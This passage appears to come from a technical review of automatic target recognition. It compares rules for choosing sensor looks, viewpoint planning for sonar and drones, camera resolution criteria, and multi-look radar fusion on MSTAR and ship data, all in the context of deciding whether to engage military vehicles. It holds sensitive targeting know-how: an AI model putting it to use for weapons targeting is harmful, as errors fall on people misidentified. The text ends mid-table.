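*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small share of the value available. Its example has two unknowns. One is an even split that hardly matters, and the other is a lopsided one that matters a lot. For instance, the first could be a tank's variant, with a loss of 0.002 for a mistake, and the second could be whether the tank is friendly, with a probability of 0.1 that it is and a loss of 1 for a mistake. Settling the variant gains 1 bit and settling the allegiance gains 0.47, so a system that maximises information gain would check the variant, although that look has only 1% of the other's value.

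Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied his measure of information to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, instead choose measurements directly by their effect on a later decision. In tests that included locating a source and managing an epidemic, they found that a much wider range of measurements was close to the best by this criterion than by information gain.

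The value of a look also depends on who uses the result. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) deals with cases where one party chooses the measurement and another acts on it by a different rule. In the example, a single look can raise the belief to at most 0.973. If a commander allows engagement only at 0.99 or more, that look can't lead to engagement, so its value on its own falls from 12.4 to zero, although its information gain doesn't change.

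It is less clear how often the two criteria disagree by much in practice. *Information-Based Adaptive Sensor Management for Sensor Networks* (Jenkins and Castañón, 2011) simulated seven cameras classifying 20 cars of two types. Choosing views by an estimate of the expected fall in classification errors was about as accurate as choosing by entropy and took about a thousandth of the computation. The paper also cites a 2005 comparison by Kreucher, Hero and Kastella, which found little difference between the two approaches for tracking. But neither study dealt with errors as unequal as a wrongful engagement and a missed threat, and this inequality is why the criteria disagree in the examples above.

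### Information gain against other rules

The simulated search in which information gain beat alert/confirm comes from Kastella and Musick (1996), in *The Search for Optimal Sensor Management*. The search covered 100 cells, and the share of looks that each method spent on the target's cell largely explains the results:

| Method | Where it looks next | Share of looks on the target's cell |
|---|---|---|
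| Direct search | Each cell in turn | 1% |
| Alert/confirm | Any cell that has just produced a detection, otherwise the next in turn | 1.15% |
| Information gain | The cell with the largest expected fall in entropy | 18.7% |
| Index rule | The cell most likely to hold the target | 23.7% |

Alert/confirm did little better than going through the cells in order. Kastella and Musick suggest that it never stayed on one cell long enough to determine what was there. They also tried a version whose confirming looks took about 6.6 times as long and were right 90% of the time, but the share on the target's cell rose only to 1.29%.

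The index rule made the fewest errors, as expected, because it is provably optimal when there is exactly one target and the sensor is equally reliable on occupied and empty cells. With five targets it did poorly because it kept directing the sensor to the first one it found. Information gain directs the sensor elsewhere once a cell's contents are nearly certain, because another look there would add little information.

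To compare information gain with Wald's test, Kastella and Musick used a formula to calculate how many looks Wald's test would need, on average, to match the error rates in their simulation. Wald's test did slightly better up to about two looks per cell and slightly worse after that. It also occasionally runs for a very long time and is awkward to use with more than two classes. Both drawbacks matter for identification, where there may be dozens of types.

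Another simulation more closely resembled the identification problem. It had two sensors and 100 cells, which contained 18 targets of a common type and 2 of a rare type. One sensor was good at detecting a target but couldn't tell the types apart, while the other could tell them apart but revealed very little about whether a cell was occupied. Using information gain to choose each look, the software used only the detection sensor at first and switched to the other after it had found something, although nobody had programmed that order. Early on, it labelled many of the rare targets as the common type, because that was the likelier answer before the second sensor had looked. These errors increased for a while before they fell. If the rare type were a friendly vehicle among enemy ones, a system that stopped looking when these errors peaked would be most likely to mistake it for an enemy.

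Kastella and Musick then chose looks by how much each was expected to raise the probability of a correct answer. This performed very badly, even though the expected gain is close to the value of a look when all errors are equally serious. After about three looks per cell, no single look could change any answer, so every look had an expected gain of zero and the software picked sensors at random. The one-look rule fails for the same reason in the worked example when the belief is 0.308.

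Information gain avoids this problem because almost any look reduces uncertainty a little. But the system can't use it alone to decide when to stop, because there is almost always more to gain, and a gain in bits can't be compared directly with the time or risk of another look. A designer could reasonably use information gain to choose among looks but would still need to consider how bad each kind of error would be to decide when to stop.

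### What the calculation assumes

The value of 12.4 assumes that the look is right 90% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because the vehicle is under a net that the test vehicles didn't have, and the software still uses 90%, the expected cost after one look is 10.8 instead of 3.6. If the software waits until one answer leads by two reports, it is wrong in 16% of cases instead of 1.2%, but after two "hostile" reports it still calculates a 0.997 probability that the vehicle is hostile. Harikumar (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, found this kind of failure in experiments on synthetic and real scientific data. Methods that choose measurements for their value to a decision could quickly reach confident but fragile decisions when effects outside the model influenced the results.

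The costs of errors matter just as much. At the peacetime cost of 1,000 for a wrongful engagement, the break-even belief rises from 0.833 to 0.980. One "hostile" report no longer raises the system's belief to that level, so the value of a single look drops from 12.4 to zero, and the system needs at least two looks before it could justify engaging. Someone also has to put the look's own cost on the same scale by judging how much delay or exposure is as bad as a given chance of a wrongful engagement, which no sensor can measure.

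Like NATO's process, the calculation assumes that the looks' errors are independent. Jenkins and Castañón call this "highly unrealistic" for sensors with similar viewpoints, because such sensors classify the object from the same features. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that Wald's two-threshold test is generally no longer the best without independence. In the extreme case, the second look always repeats the first look's result, right or wrong. Two "hostile" reports then justify a belief of only 0.973, but the software calculates 0.997 and so understates the chance that the object isn't hostile by a factor of nearly nine.

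## Which look should it take next?

To take another look, a system can move around the object for a new angle, get a closer or sharper view, or switch to another type of sensor. The best choice depends on which target types are still possible and what would tell them apart. For example, if two vehicles differ only in their rear doors, a sharper view of the front won't help distinguish them.

### Planning a path round the object

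Choosing an angle is difficult because when an object's identity is unknown, the direction it faces often is too. The system has only a record of how far it has moved since the last look. *Non-Myopic Multi-Aspect Sensing with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Ji, Parr and Carin, handles this for sonar with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when the true situation is hidden.

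The method divides each target into ranges of angle within which its echo stays roughly the same. Each pairing of a target with one of its ranges is a hidden state. The software keeps a probability for every state, and adds up the probabilities of a target's states to get the belief in that target. At each step, the software can either move the platform round by a chosen angle and measure with a chosen sensor, or stop and declare a target. Each sensing action carries a penalty, as does a wrong declaration, and the penalty can be larger for some confusions than for others.

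A simplified example without noise shows why the hidden states matter. Target A returns a strong echo from both the side and the end, while target B returns a strong echo from the side and a weak one from the end. Both targets and both views are equally likely. A strong first echo rules out "B from the end" and leaves three equally likely states, two of which are A, so the belief in A is two thirds. A second look from the same place would return another strong echo and leave that belief unchanged. If the sensor instead moves a quarter turn around the object, a strong echo means A and a weak one means B.

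The rule for choosing and stopping compares declaring now with every possible look:

V(b) = min { D(b), min over looks a of [ c(a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ] }

Here b is the current belief over the states, D(b) is the expected cost of the best declaration now, and c(a) is the cost of look a. The sum runs over the possible echoes o, and b′ is the belief after each one. The discount γ, which Ji and colleagues set at 0.95, makes later costs count slightly less. V appears on both sides, so the value of a look includes the value of the best looks that could follow it. The one-look rule in the previous section, which stopped too early, uses D(b′) instead of V(b′).

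This recursion is hard to solve exactly except for small problems. Ji and colleagues approximated the solution by working out the best action at a sample of beliefs. With 25 states, 15 actions and 25 possible echoes, this took three hours on a desktop computer of the time. The computation is done before the mission, and the software then picks each look almost instantly.

### What planning gained on measured sonar data

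The test used measured echoes from five hollow underwater targets with the same outer size and shape but different internal structures. Ji and colleagues split each recording into four frequency bands and treated the bands as four sensors. Every trial began with one look from a random angle. Each look subtracted 1 from the score, a wrong declaration subtracted 40 and a correct one added 10.

| What the software chose | Looks after the first | Correct |
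|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best single band, 5° steps) | 4 | 86.1% |
| Angle, in that same band | 2.3 on average | 91.3% |
| Band, at 5° steps | 3.1 on average | 94.7% |
| Angle and band | 2.5 on average | 97.2% |
| Angle and band, planning only one look ahead | 4 | 93.5% |

With both choices open, the software took an average of 3.5 looks, including the first, and made about a fifth as many errors as with five fixed looks.

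Planning several steps ahead probably explains only part of the full planner's advantage. The one-look-ahead version in the table always took four more looks, so it couldn't take fewer looks at easy targets and more at hard ones. In a separate test on the undivided recordings, Ji and colleagues let that version decide when to stop. The full planner then did only slightly better for the same average number of looks.

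The fixed looks were also a weak baseline, because five looks at 5° steps cover only 20° of the target. In *Adaptive Multi-Aspect Target Classification and Detection with Hidden Markov Models*, Ji, Liao and Carin tested five looks at the same five targets with wider spacing. Steps of 5° gave 77% correct and steps of 48° gave 87%. Angles chosen one at a time by information gain, which also averaged 48° apart, gave 93%. About 10 points of the 16-point gain therefore came from spreading the looks out, which needs no planning. Choosing the angles helped most with the two targets that the software confused most often, raising their rates from 79% to 88% and from 72% to 84%.

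Both methods need a model of every target that might appear, so they would still label an object of a sixth type as one of the five. These tests also applied the same penalty to a look whether the platform moved 5° or 50°, although the method allows a designer to set higher penalties for long moves or for sensors that reveal the platform.

### Why a system that can move on gives up sooner

Ji, Parr and Carin compared two versions of the planner, one in which the task ended with the declaration and one in which a new target appeared after each declaration. When the penalty for errors was low, the second version stopped looking earlier on hard targets, made its best guess and went on to the next one. It took fewer looks and made more errors.

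A look spent on a hard target is no longer available for an easy one. Suppose each look subtracts 1 point, a correct label adds 10 and an error subtracts 15. The software has narrowed an object down to two equally likely types, and six more looks would settle which it is. Guessing now has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, while taking the six looks scores 10 − 6 = 4. If this is the only object, the software should keep looking. But if easy objects that need two looks each are waiting, the same six looks would label three of them correctly and score 3 × (10 − 2) = 24. Guessing and moving on then has an expected total of 24 − 2.5 = 21.5, compared with 4 for staying.

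If the penalty for an error is 150, the guess is worth −70. Moving on gives −46, and the software should stay. Ji, Parr and Carin found the same pattern. The two versions behaved more and more alike as the penalty for errors rose from 15 to 150.

Neither version could leave a target unlabelled, so each had to guess when it stopped looking. A recogniser built this way might label the howitzer from the first section an enemy 2S1, by a narrow margin, because other vehicles were waiting. A designer can prevent this by adding non-declaration as another way to stop, with its own penalty, and by setting the penalty for a wrongful engagement high enough. The planner would still stop looking at hard cases early when other targets were waiting, but it could leave them unlabelled.

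### How much closer a camera must go

For cameras, the usual guide to sharpness is the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson drew up in 1958 for night-vision equipment. They measure sharpness in cycles, the number of pairs of light and dark bars that an observer could make out across the target. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list the cycles at which observers succeed half the time:

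- 1.0 to detect that something of military interest is there;
- 1.4 to see which way it points;
- 4.0 to recognise its class, such as a tank or a jeep;
- 6.4 to identify which member of the class it is.

With the same lens, the number of cycles across the target is inversely proportional to its distance. Recognition takes 4.0 cycles and identification takes 6.4, so a camera that is just close enough for recognition must move to 62.5% of its distance to allow identification, for example from 4 kilometres to 2.5. ACQUIRE, a US model from 1990, changed the values to 3.0 and 6.0, which means halving the distance. Instead of moving closer, the camera can use a lens that magnifies 1.6 times as much, or twice as much by the newer values. A later measure counts cycles differently, but *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* gives the same conversion factor,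 2.7, for recognition and identification, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

Succeeding half the time is a poor standard for a decision to fire. Sjaardema and colleagues give a formula for other success rates. If x is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for 50%, the probability of success with unlimited time is

P = xᴱ / (1 + xᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7x

Applied to Johnson's original values, it gives these results for the same camera and target:

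| Distance | Cycles across the target | Observers who recognise the class | Observers who identify the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 km | 4.0 | 50% | 19% |
| 2.5 km | 6.4 | 86% | 50% |
| 2.0 km | 8.0 | 94% | 69% |
| 1.4 km | 11.4 | 99% | 91% |

To go from a 50% chance of recognizing a target to about a 90% chance of identifying it, the sensor must therefore move in to roughly a third of the original distance, where it may be within range of the target's defenses.

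These numbers are only a rough guide. Johnson's values varied by about 20% either way. They also describe people looking at a display, so a recogniser needs its own curve, measured with its own software. Extra sharpness also stops helping at some point. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment in which observers identifying aircraft improved until the picture had 12 scan lines across the target, but did not improve significantly beyond that.

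Viewing angle can matter as much as distance. In a 2001 study that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% with viewing angle. Moving closer helps if the feature that distinguishes two types is in view but too small to make out, but if the feature is on the far side, the camera has to move around the target.

### What another modality can settle

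Some questions stay open at any distance and angle because the sensor doesn't measure the property in which the candidates differ. This table shows what three modalities can usually contribute to four such questions:

| Question still open | Infrared | Radar | Signal interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vehicle or unheated metal decoy? | Often settles it if the engine has run recently | Weak, because both reflect strongly | Helps only if the object transmits |
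| Metal vehicle or inflatable copy? | Helps if the copy has no heater | Often settles it, unless the copy has a metallic coating | Helps only if the object transmits |
| Air defence radar vehicle or lorry of similar outline? | Weak | May show the antenna | Settles it while the radar is on, if the signal clearly comes from that vehicle |
| Friendly or enemy crew in the same type of vehicle? | No | No | Sometimes, if the two sides use different radios |

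For the howitzer, a second sensor that only confirms a warm engine and a metal hull would add almost nothing, since the 2S1 and the M109 have both. A visible-light view of its markings, or an intercepted radio signal, would be more useful.

Conditions also limit the choice. Fog obscures visible light more than infrared, but switching to infrared can lose detail. In a 2003 test on tanks that Sjaardema and colleagues report, observers needed 7.5 cycles in visible light for a 50% success rate and 11.5 in infrared, possibly because infrared doesn't show paint colour. By those figures, an infrared camera of equal sharpness would have to move in to about 65% of the distance to do as well. A 2008 study of small boats found the opposite, with 4.0 cycles for visible light and 2.8 for one infrared band. A sensor manager therefore needs figures for its likely targets and can't rely on a general ranking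 of sensors.

In the sonar test, choosing the band improved accuracy more than choosing the angle within the best band did. This supports the idea that it is worth choosing among complementary measurements, but it doesn't show how much combining radar with infrared would help. The four sonar bands came from the same recording, so they always showed the same object from the same place, and switching between them took no time, whereas a camera that takes over from a radar has to find the object first.

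### From ranked views to learned policies

Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme (2011) asked in *Active Classification* when a system gains by changing its plan after each look. In the best case, for any group of types that remains, some noise-free look splits it in half. With 16 possible types, a system that chooses each look after seeing the last result then needs four looks, while one with a fixed list needs all 15 to be certain of covering every case. With only two types, Hollinger and colleagues found little or no benefit from changing the plan in any example they examined. A recogniser that has narrowed the object down to two candidates could therefore often work through a fixed list of views, ranked by how well each separates the pair.

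They also tested ranked views on sonar images of an explosive device attached to a ship's hull. The device was easier to make out from the side than from above. When the software took the views with the highest expected information first, it needed 8 views to label 15 of the device's pixels correctly, compared with 38 when it took them in random order. This was an early demonstration on real sonar data, but random order is a weak baseline. The software was also reordering images a vehicle had already recorded, and the pixel count doesn't show how often the system would have correctly reported a device.

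More recent work trains a neural network to choose the view. Over many simulated attempts, the network learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current situation. Musick and Malhotra had given up on this kind of reinforcement learning for fighter sensors because it couldn't handle realistic problems. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (Park and Shin, 2026) applies it to underwater debris that a vehicle can view with sonar from eight positions in a circle. One network classifies each image and updates the belief. A second network receives that belief, the positions already visited and an estimate of how the object's apparent orientation has changed. It then picks the next position or stops. In training, it was rewarded for correct answers and for reducing entropy, and penalized for distance and for each look.

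Park and Shin compared it with a planner that searches through possible futures during the mission, and with reinforcement learning that has no explicit belief:

| Method | Final accuracy | Average steps to reach 90% accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning during the mission | 93.4% | 1.63 | 70.3 ms |
| Reinforcement learning without a belief | 97.4% | 0.40 | 0.72 ms |
| Learned policy with a belief | 99.0% | 0.34 | 0.64 ms |

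The learned policy was about 110 times as fast as the planner. This matters less for an underwater vehicle, which takes far longer than 70 milliseconds to reach its next position, than it would for a radar that can redirect its beam almost instantly and has many objects to choose from. The sonar planner of Ji, Parr and Carin was also fast after three hours of preparation, but it needed a model with a small set of states and echoes, whereas Park and Shin's policy works from the output of an image classifier.

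The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The average was 0.34 steps, so the first image was probably often enough and the choice of view could make little difference. A planner with a correct model and enough computing time should do at least as well as a learned policy, so the planner's lower score probably reflects its model or limited search more than a weakness of planning in general.

The images came from objects on a turntable, with the sonar and the object in one plane. Park and Shin added artificial jitter and hid parts of the images to imitate conditions at sea. The turntable data don't cover cases a real vehicle may face, such as approaching from above, finding the object half buried or drifting from its planned position. The policy could learn which of eight clean views to prefer, but it is unknown whether that preference holds on a real seabed.

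### Drones that fly closer to unclear objects

Drones can change angle and distance in the same move. In *POMDP-based online target detection and recognition for autonomous UAVs*, Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Lesire planned such moves for a helicopter drone that had to land beside a particular model of car. The drone could fly at 30 or 40 metres, view a car from the front or the side, and move among three zones. They estimated the reliability of each view from more than 500 real images. In one situation at 30 metres, with the right car in view, the software identified it correctly 72% of the time, mistook it for another model 14% of the time, detected it without identifying it 9% of the time, and missed it 5% of the time.

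Landing beside the right car earned a reward of 10 and landing beside the wrong one brought a penalty of 100, so one 72% look was rarely enough. Each action took four to six seconds, and the software used that time to plan the next one. The drone succeeded in close to 100% of 50 simulated missions, which used its actual software and real images. The task was small, with two cars and two possible models.

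Research in 2026 has moved on to objects that a user describes in words. The survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) covers drones that adjust viewpoint, distance and sensor settings to get more informative images. These are mostly civilian search tasks, but the choice of next look is the same when a military recogniser's identification of a target is uncertain.

In *Alt-UAV*, Ryu, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the standard of evidence depend on distance. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, judges whether an object matches the description. From far away, the drone moves closer if the answer is "yes" or "unclear", and it can land only after a "yes" at close range. The software chooses where to fly using a three-dimensional map, not the model. It finds positions that are close enough, keep the object in the front camera's view and have a clear line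 of sight, and picks the one that takes the fewest moves to reach.

Flying straight towards the object at search height is a poor substitute for a planned viewing position, because the object slips below the front camera's view and the downward camera often misses it. In 476 simulated searches, the full system succeeded 55.0% of the time. Without planned viewing positions or a first check on which objects to inspect, it succeeded 47.9% of the time. With either feature alone, it succeeded 51.5% of the time. All four versions required the close-range "yes", so the test measures the benefit of getting a good view but not the benefit of requiring that "yes".

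At close range the model may output only "yes" or "no", and the drone ignores a rejected object for the rest of the search. This keeps the drone from circling one object forever, but it also prevents the model from reporting that the identification is still uncertain, when a combat recogniser most needs that option.

*SkySearcher* (Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible viewpoint by its expected information minus a penalty for distance. It favours new viewing directions and gives less weight to repeated sightings of the same landmark. When the drone detects the target with enough confidence, it closes in and keeps using the model to check, because detections from high altitude are often false. In simulation, SkySearcher's success rate was more than 58% higher than that of the best competing method. It also ran on a real drone, which needed an outside connection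 only to interpret the request before the flight.

A drone that can't move closer to a possible target can zoom in instead. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) describes software that plans where to point the camera and how far to zoom while the drone stays at altitude. Once the software's belief about the target's location has settled on one place, five separately trained networks examine it. In one search, the belief had settled on a false detection. It collapsed when the networks found nothing there, and the software went on to find the real target.

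The targets were helipads in simulated towns. At 350 metres the planned search clearly outperformed all the other methods, including those that enlarged parts of an existing image, which adds no detail. One competing method could also zoom, but only into places that a first wide scan had marked. It failed because the helipads were too small for the scan to mark anything. Any cueing system fails in the same way if its first sensor misses the target. At 100 metres a single wide scan did as well as the planned search and took less time because the camera didn't have to turn and zoom.

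## How much does another look improve identification?

The sonar and drone tests measured how much a system gains by choosing its looks well. Most tests on measured radar data instead add looks in a fixed pattern, combine the results and count the correct labels. The gains can be large, but they depend on how the software combines the looks and which errors the test counts.

### The MSTAR images

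Much of this evidence comes from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) set of radar images. DARPA and the US Air Force began collecting them in 1995 by flying a radar past parked military vehicles and recording each one from many directions. The images have a resolution of 0.3 metres, so a 6-metre vehicle spans about 20 cells. The public version covers ten vehicle types and has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition for more than 25 years.

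### The SHARP study

Ressler and colleagues tested the SHARP recogniser on nine vehicle types of similar size from the MSTAR collection. Seven were American, including the M109 howitzer, and two were Soviet-designed, the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier.

SHARP uses range profiles, so the team derived them from the images. They cut each vehicle out of its background, because a radar that tracks moving vehicles would filter out the stationary ground. A Fourier transform then turned each image into 101 profiles covering about 3.5 degrees of aspect angle. Images from separate radar passes overlapped in angle, so the team could take library templates from one pass and test profiles from another.

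Researchers tested how SHARP handled unknown vehicles by removing one of the nine types from the library and running the resulting eight-type recogniser on all nine. They repeated this for each type and averaged the results.

The test compared SHARP's original method, which averages the matching errors across looks, with Bayesian updating. For the Bayesian version, the team measured the matching errors for profiles that came from a given template's vehicle and fitted a bell curve to them. The software then uses the height of the curve at a new profile's error as the likelihood for that vehicle type in Bayes' rule.

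No such curve exists for vehicles that aren't in the library. Ressler and colleagues used a substitute that they describe as ad hoc:

likelihood of "unknown" = peak of the best type's curve − likelihood of the best type

If the best type's likelihood is 90% of its peak, "unknown" gets the other 10%, and the look multiplies the odds of that type over "unknown" by nine. At 30% of the peak, the look multiplies those odds by 3/7, and three such looks turn even odds into odds of about 13 to 1 that the vehicle is unknown.

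After ten looks, with both methods labelling 90% of the known vehicles, averaging wrongly gave 32% of the unknown vehicles a name from the library, compared with 8% for Bayesian updating.

The difference arises because averaging depends only on how well the best type fits, not on whether other types fit almost as well. Suppose one vehicle has an average error of 10 against the best type and 11 against the next, while another has errors of 12 and 30. With a threshold of 11, averaging labels the first vehicle and rejects the second. Bayesian updating favours labelling the second if an error of 12 is normal for its type, because only that type fits the data well.

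With three looks or fewer, averaging did better than converting errors into probabilities when the recogniser had to label more than 60% of the known vehicles. Ressler and colleagues explain that the conversion adds noise, which evens out only after several looks. A system that can take only one extra look may therefore do better with averaging, even though it is the cruder method.

The paper also tested the rule from the first section, under which SHARP declares a type, rejects the vehicle or requests another look after each measurement, with a forced decision after ten looks. For the same average number of looks, the rule was only slightly better than taking a fixed number, mostly when that number was small. Wald's test saved about half the looks in the earlier worked example, but there the reliability of each look was known exactly, whereas SHARP had to estimate it.

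### Why the looks had to be spaced out

Bayesian updating treats each look as independent evidence. For vehicles at this radar's frequency, Ressler and colleagues estimate that looks must be at least about 0.3 degrees apart in aspect angle to be independent.

The figure follows from how radar echoes combine. Each cell of a range profile adds up the echoes from all the reflectors at that distance, which strengthen or cancel one another depending on small differences in path length. Suppose two reflectors are 3 metres apart across the vehicle. If the viewing direction turns by θ radians, the difference between their round-trip paths changes by 2 × 3 × θ = 6θ metres. The wavelength is about 0.03 metres, so a turn of 0.03 / 6 = 0.005 radians, or 0.29 degrees, changes the difference by a full wavelength and produces a largely new pattern.

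An aircraft flying across the line of sight from 10 kilometres away must fly about 50 metres to change its viewing angle by 0.3 degrees. The averaging test used 5-degree steps, each of which would take nearly 900 metres of flight. An aircraft flying straight at the vehicle would hardly change the angle.

### What parked vehicles leave out

SHARP is meant for moving vehicles, but the MSTAR vehicles were parked. Ressler and colleagues note that the data therefore lack the effects of turning parts, vibration and the changing reflections between a moving vehicle and the ground. A moving vehicle can also shift from one range cell to the next during a measurement, which blurs the profile.

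The test also relied on all ten looks showing the same vehicle. On a busy road, the tracker may confuse two vehicles, and the software would then combine evidence about both. The templates and test profiles came from separate passes over the same vehicles, so the results are weak evidence of how well the software would identify a T-72 with different equipment on its hull.

Ressler and colleagues removed the ground around each vehicle from their images, so their recogniser couldn't use it to identify the vehicle. In this respect their study was stricter than many later ones, because the ground evidently reveals the vehicle type. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in MSTAR images, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, a modern network still identified the right type 73.3% of the time.

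### Simulated looks and real ones

Many published gains come from simulated looks. In *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System*, Thompson (2006) checked how well such results hold for real images, using a recogniser already in service on several surveillance aircraft.

In Thompson's scenario, two aircraft each take a radar image of a vehicle from about 50 kilometres, turn away by 15 degrees and take another from about 30 kilometres. The recogniser reduces each image to a label. The fusion software looks up how often each type of vehicle has produced that label at a similar angle, and multiplies these rates across the looks. This method needs very little data from each aircraft, but it can't account for how confident the recogniser was in each label.

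The library held the T-72, the BTR-70, the BRDM-2 scout car and the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft vehicle. The 2S1 howitzer and an American fuel truck, the M978, served as unknowns. In the simulated version, a program drew each label at random from estimated error rates. In the measured version, the recogniser processed real images, and Thompson repeated the test with 100 random selections of them.

After four simulated looks, the median share of vehicles correctly identified and the median share of labels that were correct both exceeded 95%. The simulation overestimated the measured results by nearly 10% across all targets. Thompson attributes most of this overestimate to the simulated recogniser, which made errors at the same rate across a wide range of angles, whereas a real recogniser makes more errors at particular angles.

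With real images, labels were 18% more reliable after two looks than after one, 25% more reliable after three and 26% more reliable after four. Most of the benefit came from the second look, and the fourth added little.

Extra looks improved identification most for unknown vehicles. The recogniser correctly called only 5% of them unknown after one look, but 55% after four. It labelled the other 45% as vehicles in its library, usually the BTR-70. In side views, it labelled more than 90% of the images of unknown vehicles as BTR-70s. Even if it labelled every real BTR-70 correctly, each BTR-70 label from that angle would multiply the odds that the vehicle was a BTR-70 rather than an unknown vehicle by only about 1.1. This is why no more than about 70% of the BTR-70 labels were right, even after four looks.

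Four combined looks also identified a smaller share of vehicles correctly than a single look from 30 kilometres. Thompson's software was designed to make its labels reliable, even if that sometimes meant identifying fewer vehicles. The result suggests that one good look can be more useful than several mixed ones, but it doesn't show that distance made the difference. The near and far images came from different radars and collections, and no pair of aircraft flew the scenario.

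### Counting time and non-declarations

Comparing accuracy alone favours more looks, because it ignores the time they take. It can also favour a recogniser that labels only easy vehicles. In *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), Laine and his adviser Kenneth Bauer dealt with both problems by searching for the settings that produce the most correct target labels for the time spent. The commander sets limits on errors and non-declarations, and the software discards any settings that exceed them, so nobody has to assign a numerical penalty to a wrongful engagement.

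Suppose a recogniser takes 10 seconds per look and correctly labels 60% of hostile vehicles with one look and 80% with two. In an hour, it can correctly label 216 hostile vehicles with one look each, but only 144 with two. One look is better by this measure, but if it labels more friendly vehicles as hostile than the commander allows, two looks are better regardless of speed.

Laine and Bauer applied the framework to measured radar data on ten types of ground target. The data came from two channels that differed in polarisation, the direction in which the radar wave vibrates. They combined the channels using either fixed logical rules or a neural network, and each method worked best under different conditions. In an earlier dissertation, Laine found that the best achievable performance depended on the number of looks the system had to take, how common each target type was, and the limits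 on errors and rejections. A gain measured under one set of limits may therefore not apply under another.

Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, added unknown vehicle types to the framework. He compared a template recogniser with one that models how the data change over a sequence of looks. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings met the commander's limits with the sequence model, but only 1% did with templates. This makes the sequence model much easier to set up, since a small change in conditions is less likely to push it outside the limits, but it doesn't make the model 25 times as accurate.

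### Recent results on ships

One of the clearest recent comparisons comes from Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026). In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, they trained networks to recognise individual ships from either one measured range profile or a sequence of them. They used one set of 93 ships of varied size and another of 100 ships that were harder to tell apart, many of them the same length. Some networks also received the aspect angle.

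| Ships | Aspect angle given? | One profile | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | No | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| Varied | Yes | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Similar | No | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Similar | Yes | 69.4% | 95.5% |

The angle matters because a range profile measures a ship's length only along the line of sight. A 100-metre ship seen 60 degrees off the bow appears about 50 metres long, as does a 50-metre ship seen end-on. A network given the angle can distinguish them. Without the angle, extra profiles helped little on the similar ships, and two other kinds of sequence network scored more than 20 points below the single-profile network.

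The 26-point gain on the similar ships is probably inflated. Brient and colleagues warn that the radar observed different ships from different angles, so the angle itself may have helped the network identify them. They consider the varied set, which has more even coverage, more reliable. On that set, the sequence removed 55% of the remaining errors when the network was given the angle and 24% when it wasn't.

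These figures compare one profile with a whole sequence, so they don't give the gain from each added look. The two tests also divided the data differently. The team built sequences from profiles that weren't consecutive, which gave the network a wider mix of angles than a ship on a steady course would. In practice, the radar would also have to estimate the angle from the ship's movement. Using these estimates hardly affected the results for sequences, and accuracy on the varied ships was 90.2%.

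For vehicles, researchers have moved to harder images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of surroundings, arguing that good results under MSTAR's ideal conditions don't show that the problem is solved. In *Multiview SAR Target Recognition Based on Adaptive Semantic-View Feature Embedding Fusion Network*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a recogniser that combines several radar views and can compensate for missing ones, which is useful when a system can't complete every planned look. It outperformed existing multi-view methods on data that included both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the second view added to the first.

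### Combining radar with cameras

The measured evidence for combining different modalities is older and thinner. Kahler and Blasch used a model to predict that a visible-light camera, an infrared camera and a radar would together identify 93% of stationary targets, compared with 70% for the best of the three alone. They checked the model against published tests:

| What the test combined | Before combining | Combined, measured | Combined, predicted |
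|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light and infrared, on ships | 88% and 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Infrared and radar | 58% and 40% | 78% | 83% |
| Several recognition programs, on infrared images only | 75% on average | 81% | 95% |

If the infrared and radar sensors' errors were independent, at least one sensor would be right 1 − 0.42 × 0.60 = 75% of the time. The combined system did slightly better, so it probably identified some targets that neither sensor could identify alone, which is possible when each sensor rules out different candidates.

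The last row adds more software to the same kind of image, without a new look, and the model overestimated the result by 14 points. The 93% prediction also assumes that the software picks the best features and aligns the sensors' data perfectly. The model multiplies its result by an alignment score between 0 and 1. At a score of 0.75, the prediction falls to 70% (0.93 × 0.75), which eliminates the whole advantage over the best single sensor.

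Newer work hasn't filled this gap. *A novel cross view fusion approach for ship targets based on ISAR* (2025) uses a neural network to convert radar images of ships to the viewpoint of an optical image before merging the two, but its evidence comes from simulations.

### Do the gains shrink as recognisers improve?

On the standard MSTAR test, another look can add little once the recogniser has enough training images. In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025), a recogniser with five training images per type was right 79% of the time from a single look, so another look could add at most 21 percentage points. With more than 70 images, it was right more than 99% of the time, so another look could add less than one point.

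Counting points can be misleading, though. The table below shows what happens if a recogniser chooses between two types by majority vote over three looks with independent errors:

| Accuracy of one look | Accuracy of three looks | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
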